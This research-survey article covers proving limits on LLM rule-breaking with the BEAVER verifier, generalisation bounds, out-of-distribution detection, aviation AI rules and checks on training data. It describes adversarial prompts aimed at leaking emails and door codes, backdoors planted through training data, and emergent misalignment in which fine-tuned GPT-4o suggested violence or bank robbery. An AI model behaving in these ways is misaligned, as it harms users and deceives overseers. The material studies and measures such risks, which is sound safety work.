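Researchers can prove limits on how often a large language model breaks a rule when answering a single prompt, even if the model is far too large for verifiers that analyse a network layer by layer. The proof concerns the model's possible answers and uses the network only as a source of probabilities.

### A tree of possible answers

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a special one that ends the answer. The software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The possible answers form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete answer. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. If a model begins with "I"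 40% of the time and follows "I" with "can't" half the time, 20% of its answers begin "I can't".

With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and answers of L tokens, the tree of possible answers has |V|^L leaves. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴ leaves. Checking every leaf and adding up the probabilities of the bad answers would give the exact failure rate, but there are too many leaves to check.

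Nazeri and colleagues point out that the tree's size does not depend on the number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters takes longer to run than one with 4 billion, but if they share a vocabulary, their trees are the same size. A few answers usually have much more probability than the rest, so a verifier can check those and treat everything else as unknown.

### How BEAVER searches the tree

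*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a verifier that works this way. The verifier stores the part of the tree it has explored in a "token trie", where answers that begin the same way share a path. The ends of the explored paths make up the "frontier". Each end is a complete answer that satisfies the rule, a complete answer that violates it, or an unresolved branch.

At each step, BEAVER takes the likeliest unresolved branch. If the branch is a partial answer, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token and adds the new branches to the frontier. If it is a complete answer, an oracle judges it. The frontier then gives two limits on the probability that the model's answer satisfies the rule:

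lower bound = total probability of the answers known to satisfy it

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the answers known to violate it

Here is an example with invented probabilities. A user writes a prompt to make a chatbot reveal a door code, 4471. The rule is that the answer must not contain the code. The model can start with "No", "4471" or "Maybe".

| Step | Likeliest unresolved branch | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
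|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer (1.00) | Runs the model: "No" 0.70, "4471" 0.20, "Maybe" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "No" (0.70) | Runs the model: answer ends 0.63, continues 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "No", ended (0.63) | Oracle: satisfies the rule | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | "4471" (0.20) | Runs the model: answer ends 0.19, continues 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | "4471", ended (0.19) | Oracle: violates the rule | 0.63 | 0.81 |

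After three runs of the model, BEAVER has proved that the chatbot reveals the code between 19% and 37% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points is the total probability of the three branches it has not resolved. BEAVER could have skipped one run, because an answer that starts with the code breaks the rule however it continues. When no continuation can undo a violation, BEAVER can reject the whole branch at once.

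The user sets a tolerance, which could be 0.10 in the example, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. A branch is never more likely than the one it grows from, so any such verifier must expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

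Another rule favoured parts of the tree where violations had already appeared. For one model, it determined whether 178 of 300 coding prompts were safe, compared with BEAVER's 157, but it used 30% more runs.

### Tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks. In the first, the prompt lists five people's email addresses and asks for a sixth, and the model must not produce any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron company's emails. In the second, the model must continue a program without adding insecure code. In the third, it must finish a sentence without producing toxic text. Each prompt also included instructions meant to make the model produce the forbidden output.

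They called a prompt "safe" if BEAVER proved that the model satisfies the rule at least 90% of the time, and "risky" if BEAVER proved that it doesn't. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and unsettled prompts out of 300:

| Model | Parameters | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
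| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The largest model was no harder to verify than the smallest, apart from needing more hardware. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER ran Llama-3.3-70B an average of 511 times per prompt and Qwen3-4B 560 times. A coding or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

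BEAVER was compared with a verifier that samples complete answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On email addresses, the two reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The figure of 7.6 makes sampling look worse than it is. This sampler had to find specific answers whose probabilities added up to more than 10%, which is slow when a model can be toxic in thousands of ways. Someone willing to accept 95% confidence could use the Clopper-Pearson method instead. If 7 of 10 sampled answers are toxic, the failure rate is at least 35%, and ten answers of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model. BEAVER's real advantage is that its limits hold with certainty.

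"Safe" is also a weak verdict here, since a model that gave a toxic answer one time in ten would qualify. Proving that failures are rare is much harder. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raised the average number of runs per toxicity prompt from 82 to 4,068, but the average gap between the bounds only fell from 0.27 to 0.18. At that rate, BEAVER cannot realistically show that a model fails less than once in a million answers.

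The verdict also depends on how the software picks tokens. The main tests used the model's unaltered probabilities, but many chatbots favour the more likely tokens, which makes the tree narrower and easier to search. When the software always picked the most likely token, Qwen3-4B had 31 risky toxicity prompts instead of 52, and all the toxicity prompts were settled.

### Proving harm but never safety

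In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues used the same tree to look for very rare harmful answers. Their program adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, which gives a sound lower bound on the chance of harm. It can therefore prove that a prompt is unsafe, but not that one is safe, because it gives no upper limit on the chance of harm in the branches it never visited.

The program decides where to search using 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average activations that the two sets produce in the network gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours branches that are fairly likely and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search may find little, but the bound is still valid because every answer it counts is in the tree.

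In one test, the prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson range for the failure rate was 0 to 5%. The guided search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, it proved a rate of at least 2 in 100 trillion. If that were the true rate, a billion such prompts a day would produce a harmful answer about once every 120 years. The bound alone is therefore no reason to worry, though the true rate could be far higher.

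A later version of the BEAVER paper compares BEAVER with Nazeri and colleagues' search on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, using Wadhwa and colleagues' own implementation of the search. With the same budget for each prompt, BEAVER proved 47 of the 50 toxicity prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, and the search proved 20. But the test was whether failures exceed 10%, which favors BEAVER. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find very unlikely answers, such as one with a probability of 4 in 10 million, which BEAVER would leave unresolved with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

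### From one prompt to many

A developer usually cares about more than one prompt, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set, which they built by combining requests with adversarial instructions. Applying Clopper-Pearson to the number of risky prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the email prompts in the full set are risky for every model tested. Unsettled prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

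*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying such sets of prompts. A Lumos program represents the possible prompts as a graph, which is a set of items with links between them. To test conversations, for example, the items could be harmful questions, with links between similar ones. The program picks a question at random, then a related one, then a third, and a judge checks whether all three answers are safe. Repeating this many times gives a statistical limit on how often such conversations include an unsafe answer.

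They used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about pictures. A simulator produced road scenes, about 200 for each case, and each question had a known answer of yes or no. These are the 95% ranges for the share of correct answers:

| Question about | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Turning right | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
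| Stopping for a barrier | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Stopping for a barrier | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Recognising an obstacle | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Recognising an obstacle | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's collapse on right turns in the rain a critical safety failure, which seems too strong. The turn was always possible, so the judge marked every "no" as wrong. In their example, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. Llava's result on stopping in clear weather is more worrying. It did worse than random guessing, and in one case it said the road was clear when a barrier was in front of the car.

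Lumos can also use BEAVER's bounds in place of single answers. Across ten sets of adversarial prompts, this put the average chance that Qwen3-4B would reveal a private email address at 24% or more. When the researchers instead sampled one answer to each prompt with the model's default settings, the range was 1% to 6%. The 24% covers everything the model could generate, including answers that users with the default settings would rarely see.

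### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these guarantees is relative to an oracle. Whether a program is secure is undecidable in general, so the oracle for code looks for 64 known patterns of insecure code. "Safe" therefore means that these patterns are rare, and the oracle would miss a new kind of mistake. The email oracle can't distinguish between an address the model memorized and one it guessed from the five examples in the prompt. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, the oracle classified as harmful any answer that mentioned Scapy, an ordinary networking tool.

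The toxicity oracle is itself a trained network that gives each text a score. In an earlier set of tests, raising the threshold for toxicity from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 232 to 201 out of 318. Both counts are sound for the threshold used, but the proof does not establish which threshold better matches what people mean by toxic.

BEAVER's tests also covered only very short answers. They stopped at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, so they would miss toxic text that began at the 33rd token. Longer answers have more branches, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search runs into the same explosion as other methods. The problem is worse for systems that act over many steps.

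For models that reason before they answer, for example, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning, then used BEAVER to examine the answers that could follow it. In the coding task, 22% of one model's apparently safe chains of reasoning led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky, as did 49% of another's. In the cases they inspected, the answer continued the draft code in the reasoning, which had stopped before the insecure line. Someone who reads only the reasoning can therefore miss a risk, but each BEAVER proof covers only one chain of reasoning.

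Even the "deterministic" bounds varied a little between identical runs, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Two such runs could disagree on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts.

### Why nobody can cover every prompt this way

BEAVER's proof for one prompt gives no guarantee about a different prompt, even if only a word has changed. A Lumos certificate covers a set of prompts, but only on average, so an attacker can still pick the worst prompt in the set or write one that isn't in it.

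Testing a large language model on every prompt is infeasible, because there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens and each has its own tree of possible answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that sees only a model's answers must, in the worst case, query every prompt, since any prompt it skips could be the one that fails. A verifier that reads the weights might avoid this, although some questions about transformers are undecidable when the input can be any length.

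Agarwal and colleagues suggest restricting the claim to prompts that fit a compact description, such as a grammar, and replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states and a number attached to each move between them. Mathematicians already have methods for analysing such machines. So far the conversion handles a one-layer transformer, and it requires a table of the model's outputs for every pair of strings up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

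### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers can already prove that a property of a small transformer holds for infinitely many inputs, as long as the inputs are all close to one sentence. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied models that classify a sentence as positive or negative. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers, and the property is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same when those numbers change by no more than a set limit. The proof covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's numbers are within that limit. This kind of proof covers many inputs but a single label, whereas BEAVER considers many answers to a fixed prompt.

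The main difficulty is again the multiplication in attention. If x and y are between 0 and 1, their product is at most x and at most y. Earlier work used one of these limits throughout. The smaller of the two is tighter, but it isn't a linear function, so a verifier can't easily pass it to the next layer. Liu and colleagues rewrite it as x − ReLU(x − y), which lets them use the straight-line methods verifiers already have for ReLU. In 1,400 tests on ten models, including a small version of the language model BERT, this gave tighter limits in most cases. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

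A few proofs cover inputs of unlimited length, but they are for recurrent models, which compress all earlier input into a memory of fixed size. Suppose each new token multiplies a number in that memory by 0.9 and then adds something between −0.1 and 0.1. If the number starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range however many tokens follow, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This bound is a loop invariant, like the one for the factorial program. A transformer has no such fixed-size memory, because its attention goes back to every earlier token.

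*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* uses this idea to prove that small models classify a document the same way however many slightly altered copies of a passage come before it. Proofs covering any text made from a given set of tokens were informative mainly when the set contained only one token. The models gradually forget earlier text, which makes these proofs possible but also limits what the models can do. After 4,096 more tokens, some models retained no detectable evidence of the document.

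## What does knowledge of the training data guarantee?

Verifiers and testers examine a finished network, but its developers also know which examples it learned from. A low error on those examples does not by itself guarantee a low error on new ones. A program that stored a million labelled pictures in a table would make no mistakes on them and could still be wrong about every new one. Any such guarantee must therefore account for how much the network could have memorised.

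### The simplest generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a proved limit on a system's error on new inputs from the same source as its training data. The simplest one is:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The true error is the fraction of new inputs the network gets wrong, and the training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. H is the set of networks that training could have produced, and |H| is its size. There are n training examples, which must be independent. The bound can fail if the examples happen to be unrepresentative, and the probability that it fails is at most δ.

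The proof starts with a single network chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its true error exceeds its error on n random examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training picks a network using the data, so the bound must hold for every network in H at once. The chance that it fails for at least one is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the added term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a finite H is unrealistic for weights that can be any real number. On a computer, though, each weight has a limited number of bits, so |H| is finite.

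Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 416,000 bits, so |H| is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 288,000. With a million independent examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(288,000 / 2,000,000), or about 0.38. A network that made no mistakes in training could therefore be wrong up to 38% of the time, which for a yes-or-no question is only a little better than guessing at random. Above about 90,000 parameters, the added term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless.

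If the network makes no training errors, a sharper version of the bound replaces the square root with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is about 29% here. With only one network in H, this becomes ln(1/δ) / n, or about 3/n, which is the rule for a system that passes n tests. Using the training examples as tests raises the numerator from about 3 to 288,000. If the developer had a million fresh examples, testing on those would be far more informative.

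### Shorter descriptions give tighter bounds

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a version of the bound that replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). P(h) is the weight given to network h before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible networks sum to 1. Equal weights give the original formula. The weights can instead favour networks with short descriptions, which makes the bound tighter if training finds one of those networks.

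A developer can compress the trained network's file and count the bits. If the compressed file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If the 13,000-parameter network compresses from 416,000 bits to 20,000 without making more mistakes on the training data, the added term falls from 0.38 to about 0.08.

This works because a short file can't hold many memorised answers. A million random yes-or-no labels take a million bits to record, so a 20,000-bit network that gets a million labels right has almost certainly found a pattern in them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) likewise compares the length of the training sample with the length of the explanation that a learner extracts from it.

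Wilson uses this to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still do well on new data, which puzzled many researchers. Older theories give weaker guarantees the more a network could have learned, whereas the compression bound depends on what it did learn. The bound can give informative limits even for some models with billions of parameters.

PAC-Bayes ("PAC" for "probably approximately correct") bounds save more bits by covering a collection of similar networks. Suppose the last 24 of each weight's 32 bits can take any value without affecting the training error. Describing the collection then takes only 8 bits per weight, which cuts the added term from 0.38 to about 0.19. The guarantee applies to a network picked at random from the collection. Similarly, a compression bound applies to the compressed network, which may not be the one the developer deploys.

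Than and Phan (2025) tried to remove this limitation in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. They divide the possible inputs into regions and count the training examples in each. For a large, unmodified image classifier with a 20% error on separate validation images, their formula gives an upper limit of 30% on the error. They say the formula needs no assumption about the type of network or how it learned.

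The formula can't be right as stated, because it depends on the network only through its training error. It would give an even lower error limit to the table of stored pictures, which makes no training errors but can be wrong about every other picture. A valid bound needs some way to distinguish the network from the table, such as a limit on description length or a set of fresh examples.

### An average does not settle a particular case

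Suppose two networks give the same answer to every possible input except one photograph, in which only the first network recognises a pedestrian. If the photograph wasn't in the training data, both networks have the same training error, so the simplest bound gives both the same limit on error. That bound therefore can't establish whether either network recognises the pedestrian.

A developer could try to make the average error rate so low that individual failures hardly matter, but this takes an enormous amount of data. For the network that compresses to 20,000 bits, establishing a limit of one error in a billion would require the network to make no mistakes on about 14 trillion training examples. Fresh tests could establish the same limit with 3 billion examples.

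### How much of the input space can examples cover?

A developer could also try to collect examples from every part of the input space, but this is practical only when the network has few inputs. If the developer divides the range of each input into ten parts, a network with five inputs has 10⁵ cells. A million examples spread evenly at random would put ten in the average cell and leave only about five cells empty. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 inputs, so there are 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and a million images would occupy at most one cell in 10⁷⁷⁸.

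Even for a network with five inputs, having a training example in every cell doesn't prove that the network behaves correctly. The ACAS Xu networks accept distances of up to 60,760 feet, so a cell spanning a tenth of that range covers more than a mile. The same cell could include an aircraft about to collide and one with time to turn. An example shows whether the network is correct throughout its cell only if neither the correct answer nor the network's answer changes there. For a small network, a verifier can often prove that the network's answer doesn't change. Someone has to establish separately that the correct answer doesn't change, because that depends on the aircraft and not on the network.

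The usual reply for images is that almost all of those 10⁷⁸⁴ cells contain something like television static, which no camera would ever produce. This reply relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie close to a region with far fewer dimensions. If handwritten digits varied in only ten independent ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, there would be 10¹⁰ cells to cover, which is still a lot but not absurd.

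The reply is probably correct, and it helps explain how networks can learn from only a million pictures. But a proof about "every realistic picture" needs a precise description of the region, which raises the pedestrian problem again. Known pictures are points inside the region and don't show where it ends. A network that generates pictures, like the one in the road-scene benchmark, covers only the pictures it can generate. A network trained to recognise realistic pictures would make mistakes. Attackers also don't have to stay inside the region, since altering a few pixels can take a picture out of it without anyone noticing.

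### When the source of inputs changes

All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known bound for when they don't. Leaving out the allowance for limited samples, it is:

error on new source ≤ error on old source + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how much the old and new inputs differ, relative to the type of network in use. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of such networks, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The term λ is the lowest total error, on the old source plus the new one, that any single network of that type can achieve.

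To see why the bound holds, let h be the trained network and h* the one with the lowest total error. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the new source than on the old one, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound's three terms.

Estimating d requires inputs from the new source, though they don't need labels. But λ also depends on the correct labels for the new source, so it cannot be estimated from the old source's data alone, however much there is.

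Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay their loans and is wrong about 2% of them. The bank then opens a branch in another town, where the applications look the same, so d is 0. But a large factory there has closed, and 30% of applicants would have the opposite outcome to applicants with the same applications in the first town. Any model that gives one answer per application must be wrong about those applicants in one of the towns, so λ is at least 30%. The model's error in the new town could be as high as 32%, and the bank would see nothing unusual in the applications.

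### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network could also withhold its answer when an input is unlike its training data. Reliably identifying such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. The detector must recognize unfamiliar inputs even though it learns only from familiar ones.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, meaning those from a different source than its training data. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error, whichever permitted sources the inputs come from. Detection isn't learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, because the same input might come from either source.

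Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the training distribution and the out-of-distribution inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, in this case, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a grey picture of 784 pixels with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

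Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, placed no limit on the type of detector and still found that a lack of overlap isn't enough. They also found several extra assumptions that make detection possible:

| Assumption about the inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No |
| At least a fixed distance separates them | Yes |
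| They never overlap, and one of the two sources has a density that changes smoothly | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs are spread through a region with no holes or dents | Yes |

Without an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie, a detector can't determine whether the gap between two training examples contains familiar or unfamiliar inputs. But if unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.2 away from familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within 0.2 of a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate.

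The number of examples needed can also be a problem here. If the familiar inputs fill the tiny network's square, we can divide the square into 225 cells, each small enough that one example per cell covers the whole square. For a network with 784 inputs instead of two, the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ cells.

"No" in the table means no method works for every pair of sources the assumption allows. A method may still work well for one pair, which is probably why detectors often do better in practice than you would expect from the theory. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for pictures whose subjects and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones, but they warn against expecting one detector to work everywhere. A detector based on distance will also miss a pedestrian picture with a few altered pixels, because that picture is very close to a familiar one.

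### Declaring where a system is meant to work

Aviation engineers describe realistic pictures by the conditions in which the cameras take them, rather than pixel by pixel. An operational domain is the declared range of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the runway-alignment cameras, it might cover the aircraft's speed, the width of the runway, the height of the sun and the amount of rain. Other instruments can measure some of these directly, so the aircraft doesn't need to rely on the network to detect that it has left the domain.

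In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, and for controls on the quality and representativeness of its data. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA's expected requirements also include a record of where the data came from and a check that the test data cover the whole domain.

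Completeness means the data reach every part of the domain. Representativeness means conditions appear in about the same proportions as in real use. The two can conflict. If one landing in 10,000 takes place in thick fog, a representative set of 10,000 landing pictures will contain about one taken in fog, far too few to test the network in those conditions. Adding 500 more fog pictures makes the set more complete but less representative, so the developer then has to give them less weight when estimating the average error.

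EASA's suggested methods for showing completeness include dividing the domain into cells, as in the calculation above. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many conditions. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give 10 billion combinations.

A less demanding check, which EASA is also expected to use, requires only that the data include every combination of values for any two conditions. Ten conditions with ten values each form 45 pairs with 100 combinations per pair, or 4,500 in total. Each example covers 45 of these, so a few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough. But this check can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and worn markings. Even a single combination of values for all ten conditions includes an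 enormous number of different pictures.

EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, gives guidance on choosing methods to check whether data are complete and representative. These checks show engineers where data are missing, but they don't establish that the list of conditions being checked is complete. If nobody thought to list tyre marks that look like a centre line, the data can pass every check without containing any examples of them.

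### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's requirements aren't binding yet. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but Ryan wrote that it was still to come.

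In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on further guidance. The new guidance extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may run with little or no human intervention.

The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is late. In August 2025 its publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example uses to follow in mid-2027. The delay matters because EASA is expected to accept the standard as a way of complying with its rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

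### Proving which data a model learned from

All this assumes that the developer has described the training data truthfully. A buyer or regulator may want proof, especially since a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that testing won't find.

A developer can at least make later changes to the training record detectable. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes computing a short digital fingerprint of the data and every training step, then signing it. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint. An inspector who repeats the training from that record should get the same network, if the computation is exactly repeatable.

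Repeating the whole training run is usually too expensive. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that small hardware variations prevent two large runs from ending with exactly the same weights. Cryptography could in principle prove that a model was trained on the declared data, but they judge the available methods too slow to be practical.

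One proposed check repeats only part of the training, which takes less computation than repeating all of it. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. If the developer falsified 200 of 1,000 intervals, repeating ten at random has an 89% chance of including at least one falsified interval. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1%.

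Another check relies on memorisation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector can measure how much the model's predictions improve over an interval of training, for the texts the developer declared and for texts the model never saw. The inspector then finds the mark that separates the least-improved 10% of unseen texts from the rest. Any declared texts that the developer secretly skipped should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below this mark. If only 1% of all the declared texts do, the developer probably skipped no more than a tenth of them. The check is quick enough to apply to every interval.

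The starting weights also need checking. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first, then present the resulting weights as untrained. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data.

Choi and colleagues' checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and they caught a wide range of attacks in experiments on two language models. But the researchers don't claim that the checks are provably secure. Changing a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, and the researchers say that any check requiring much less computation than retraining will almost certainly miss such a change.

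## When do systems behave in ways their training data did not suggest?

A developer can have a complete and accurate record of the training data and still not know how the trained system will behave. Training twice on the same data can produce systems that behave differently, and examples about one subject can change a system's behaviour on many others.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose every training example for the tiny network had x2 = 0. Both hidden units would then compute ReLU(x1), so y would be 2 × ReLU(x1). A simpler network that ignores x2 and outputs 2 × ReLU(x1) would give the same output as the tiny network on every training example and on every test from the same source. But at (−0.5, 1) the tiny network outputs 0.5 and the simpler one outputs 0. The developer could never tell which network they had by testing on more data of the same kind.

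D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same design and data and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. These are some of their results, where the last column measures how much accuracy varied from copy to copy:

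| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy varied between copies of the classifier more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. The copies that did slightly better on ordinary pictures were not detectably better on corrupted ones, so a developer couldn't use accuracy on ordinary pictures to pick a robust copy. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, was much more accurate on corrupted pictures, but its copies still varied.

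Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in diabetics differed more in their results when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

In the bank example, no single model could do well in both towns. Here a good model may exist, and training may sometimes produce it, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it over the others. An ordinary generalisation bound doesn't help, because the corrupted pictures come from a different source than the training data. Testing each copy on pixelated pictures would help, but only if the testers think to check for pixelation.

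### Bad code and bad character

Developers usually train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts against what its makers want.

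The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a control experiment in which the effect largely disappears if the same flawed code is presented as material for a security course, so the flaws alone don't explain it. The model apparently also learned something about the sort of assistant that would give people bad code without telling them. An inspector who compared only the code in the two datasets would find no difference.

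In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The researchers also identified patterns in the model's activations that they associate with unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

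The likely explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning brought them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero when a few directions that existed in the model's activations before fine-tuning were blocked during it. So the behaviour did have a source in the training data, but it was in the original text, and someone checking only the 6,000 programming examples would miss it.

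### Which models are affected?

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid misalignment by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill.

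*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link with model size in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the second used models of at most 70 billion parameters and most of its datasets contained something other than insecure code.

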